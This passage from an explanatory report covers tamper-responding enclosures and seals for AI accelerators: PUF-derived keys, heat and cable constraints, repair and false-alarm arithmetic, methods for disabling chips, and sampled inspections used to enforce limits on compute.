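h = w ⊕ x.

At a later start it measures w′, which differs from w in a few bits, and calculates

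w′ ⊕ h = x ⊕ (w ⊕ w′).

This is x with an error wherever the two measurements differ. If there are at most t errors, the code recovers x, and the device calculates w = x ⊕ h and derives its key from w. If there are more than t errors, the device can't reliably recover the key.

Suppose the measurement has 1,000 bits, heat and age change up to 30 of them, and t is 50. Drilling a hole that changes 200 bits destroys the key, but a very fine probe that changes only 15 might leave it intact. A larger t makes an honest owner less likely to lose the key on a hot day, but also lets an attacker disturb more of the mesh.

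| | Battery-backed monitoring | Key derived from the enclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Attack while the power is off | Erases the keys at once | Fails to recreate the key at the next start |
| Attack while the chip is running | Can respond within milliseconds | May take seconds to notice, and only if the device measures again |
| Battery | Necessary | Unnecessary |
| Main weakness | A failed battery or faulty sensor can destroy the keys | The key is exposed inside the device while the chip uses it |

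Petrie and Aarne recommend adding active sensors to a PUF to detect attacks on a running chip. They also point out that losing a key limits an owner only if the accelerator can't work without it. The manufacturer could encrypt essential firmware or calibration values with the key, but an attacker who obtained one unencrypted copy of the firmware, perhaps from a dishonest employee, could use it on every chip. Calibration values that differ for each chip would be better, provided the attacker couldn't work them out by testing the chip.

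### Heat, cables, repairs and size

The two reports that examine enclosures for AI accelerators in most detail both propose flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs. In a flexHEG, a small processor with a published design checks an accelerator's work against agreed rules, and a secure enclosure protects both. Petrie, Aarne and two colleagues published the interim report in 2024, and the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency commissioned the fuller 2025 report.

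Heat is the most obvious difficulty. Petrie and Aarne give a figure of up to 1,200 watts for an NVIDIA B200. The 2024 report estimated what would happen if a chip had to lose 700 watts through a copper wall 2 centimetres thick. If q is the power, L the thickness, k the material's thermal conductivity and A the area of the die, the temperature difference across the wall is

q × L / (k × A) = 700 × 0.02 / (401 × 0.00082),

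or just over 42°C. With the outside held at 20°C, the die would be at about 62°C, which is acceptable.

But a sensing mesh needs insulation around its tracks, and most electrical insulators conduct heat badly. By the same calculation, a layer of ordinary plastic 0.1 millimetres thick, with a conductivity of about 0.2 W/m·K, would add more than 400°C. The part of the enclosure over the die therefore needs a special material, or the mesh has to go somewhere else.

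Petrie and Aarne suggest putting the chip's cooling plate inside the enclosure as well. Coolant could pass through the wall, or circulate in a sealed loop that transfers heat through the wall to a second loop outside. For air cooling, they propose a metal-coated foam that lets air through but gives an attacker no straight path for a tool. Radio sensors would detect changes in the foam's shape.

Cables also have to pass through the enclosure, and an attacker can tap them outside it, so the accelerator should encrypt the data they carry. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting an H100's PCIe traffic would take computing power equal to about 0.5 per cent of the chip's total, and encrypting its NVLink traffic about 3 per cent. Encrypting all traffic to its high-bandwidth memory would take about 11 per cent, which is a good reason to put the memory inside the enclosure too. Dedicated circuits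 can do the encryption, and Blackwell already encrypts NVLink traffic.

Repairs are harder to reconcile with an enclosure that nobody should open. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,000 H100s, the work stopped 466 times in 54 days, and Meta attributed 78 per cent of the unexpected interruptions to confirmed hardware problems. Many of these problems may not have required opening a machine. Suppose, though, that 2 per cent of accelerators need a physical repair each year. An enclosure around one accelerator then has a 2 per cent chance of needing repair. For an enclosure around a rack of 72, the chance is

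1 − 0.98⁷² ≈ 77 per cent.

Operators could leave failed accelerators in place and rely on spares. If a rack needs only 68 of its 72 accelerators, the chance that more than four fail in the first year is about 1.5 per cent, though this chance rises as failures accumulate. Petrie and Aarne expect this approach to be easier in NVIDIA's NVL72 racks, where every accelerator connects to central switches, than in Google's grid layout, where a failed chip disrupts the routes between others.

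Large enclosures are still attractive because they don't have to fit tightly around a particular chip, so engineers can probably design them faster. However, an attacker who gets into one reaches many accelerators at once. At the extreme, the enclosure is the whole building. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes purpose-built facilities with strict partitions and one-way data links, and considers them possible with proven technology. These facilities are meant to protect models from foreign states, and they don't constrain an owner who controls the building.

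### Costs, prototypes and open questions

Petrie and Aarne guess that buyers would ordinarily tolerate a cost increase of 1 to 2 per cent, rising to 5 per cent if a regulation required it and 20 per cent with strong political support. On a $30,000 accelerator, these increases come to $300–600, $1,500 and $6,000. An enclosure should cost no more than these amounts, but nobody has published a price for one that meets these limits. According to the 2024 report, there is no major reason to expect a high cost per unit, but the cost would depend on the design.

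Petrie and Aarne estimate that a complete development programme would cost $10 million to $100 million. They would begin with a tamper-evident enclosure, which they estimate would take 2 to 10 person-years to adapt from existing methods and could be ready in one to three years. A tamper-responding enclosure strong enough to resist a state acting openly might need a separate project.

The interim report describes a flexHEG prototype that costs under $5,000 a unit, most of it for the AI processor. Its developers didn't intend it to meet all the security requirements. The 2025 report mentions a prototype that takes detailed measurements of power use. Both prototypes can demonstrate how to monitor an accelerator, but they don't show that an enclosure can keep out a skilled attacker.

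In 2024, Petrie and colleagues considered it unclear whether a state could break the best existing enclosures. A year later, Petrie and Aarne thought states probably could, although they couldn't estimate the cost per device. They knew of no public attack on the current IBM and Private Machines products, but an older IBM device had been broken into. Manufacturers publish little about how their enclosures work, so the lack of public attacks is weak evidence that the current products are secure.

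### Erasing keys or disabling the chip

Erasing the chip's keys is enough to protect stored model weights if the weights are encrypted and the attacker has no other copy of the key. It also prevents the chip from signing further attestation reports. But an owner who wants to escape a usage limit may need neither the weights nor the reports, as long as the chip still computes. To stop that owner, the tamper response has to make the chip unusable.

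One proposal is to scatter thousands or millions of antifuses through the chip and design its arithmetic circuits to stop working once the antifuses are set. Charged capacitors would supply the power to set them, even if someone had cut the power cable. Petrie and colleagues ask whether an automated ion beam could repair the antifuses cheaply, which would undermine the method. The manufacturer would also have to build the antifuses into the chip, so for existing chips the capacitors could instead send a damaging voltage into sensitive circuits.

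Physical destruction is another option. BSides Las Vegas' *Thwarting Key Extraction and Supply Chain attacks by Detonating GPUs* (2025), a summary of a conference talk, describes eight tests with small explosive charges. Four destroyed the chip, one knocked it loose, and three left it intact or had no clear effect. The summary calls the method suitable for "immediate deployment", but lists permits, staff training, containment and transport approval as work still to do. In a data centre, a false alarm could injure technicians working beside the servers.

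### What false alarms would cost

Suppose each enclosure has a 0.1 per cent chance of a false alarm in a year, and each alarm permanently disables the accelerator inside. An owner with 10,000 accelerators in separate enclosures would lose an average of

10,000 × 0.001 = 10 accelerators a year.

Losing 10 accelerators a year at $30,000 each would cost $300,000, or 0.1 per cent of the price of all 10,000. The disruption would also be small, because work on that many accelerators would already be interrupted about 2,000 times a year if it stopped as often per accelerator as Meta's did.

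But alarms may not be independent. If a cooling failure pushed every temperature sensor outside its range, the owner could lose all 10,000 accelerators, worth $300 million, in an afternoon. A saboteur might cause such a failure, so Petrie and colleagues require that nobody be able to trigger the tamper response maliciously on a large scale.

A staged response would limit the damage from false alarms. The enclosure could erase its keys and stop the chip after one abnormal reading, then disable the chip permanently only if a different kind of sensor confirmed the intrusion. After a false alarm, the manufacturer could inspect the machine and install new keys. However, an attacker who could fool either sensor would keep a chip that might still be usable.

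Even a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent a year is hard to achieve with a sensor that has to respond quickly. A sensor that takes a reading every millisecond takes about 31.5 billion a year. If one bad reading triggers the alarm, the chance of an error in each reading must be below about 3 in 100 trillion. Requiring three bad readings in a row raises this limit to about 1 in 31,000, if errors are independent, and delays the response by only two milliseconds. Slow changes such as ageing affect many readings in a row, so repeated readings won't filter them out.

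A low false-alarm rate is also hard to prove. To be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below 0.1 per cent a year, a manufacturer would need to run about 3,000 enclosures for a year without a false alarm. The chips inside should run at full heat, because idle chips stress the sensors much less.

An independent laboratory should also try to break in through every wall and every opening for cables or coolant, with the main power on and off. It has to confirm that the keys are erased, or that the chip no longer works, before an attacker could interfere, and not just that an alarm was logged. If an owner reports a false alarm, the regulator should collect the dead accelerator, since the owner may have triggered the alarm while trying to break in.

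### Inspecting a sample of machines

A tamper-evident seal needs a number or a random pattern that the inspector records when fitting it. Otherwise the owner can open the machine and apply an identical new seal. Petrie and Aarne suggest using seals and continuous video, as is done when monitoring nuclear materials. They acknowledge that some Cold War seals could apparently be defeated, but think it would be hard to defeat the seals on a large share of a data centre's accelerators without anyone noticing.

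Inspectors don't have to visit every machine. As with sampling chips for trojans, if a share f is altered and they check n at random, the chance of finding at least one is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

| Share altered | Machines inspected | Chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 95% |
| 0.1% | 300 | 26% |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 95% |

The formula assumes a very large fleet. In a fleet of 10,000 with ten altered machines, about 2,600 inspections would give a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one, fewer than the formula gives, because inspectors don't check the same machine twice. Repeated visits also help. If the same 0.1 per cent of machines stay altered, five visits with a new random sample of 300 each time have about a 78 per cent chance of finding at least one.

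These figures assume that the inspector always recognises tampering. If the inspector recognises it only half the time, the chance in the first row falls from 95 to about 78 per cent. Inspectors can measure their success rate by having colleagues alter a few test machines and mix them with untouched ones.

Inspectors must also choose machines at random, and the owner must not learn the choice early enough to repair or swap them. On arrival, inspectors should draw serial numbers from the manufacturer's records and ask to see those machines immediately. If 1 per cent of machines have been altered, a sample of 300 will contain three altered ones on average, so an owner who can claim that three machines are "away for repair" may hide all the evidence. Inspectors should therefore trace every missing machine and supervise any repair that breaks a seal.

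Inspecting a sample of machines is much better for enforcing a limit on large-scale computing than for preventing theft. An owner who needs thousands of unlocked chips has to alter so many machines that inspectors will find some, but a thief may need to alter only one.
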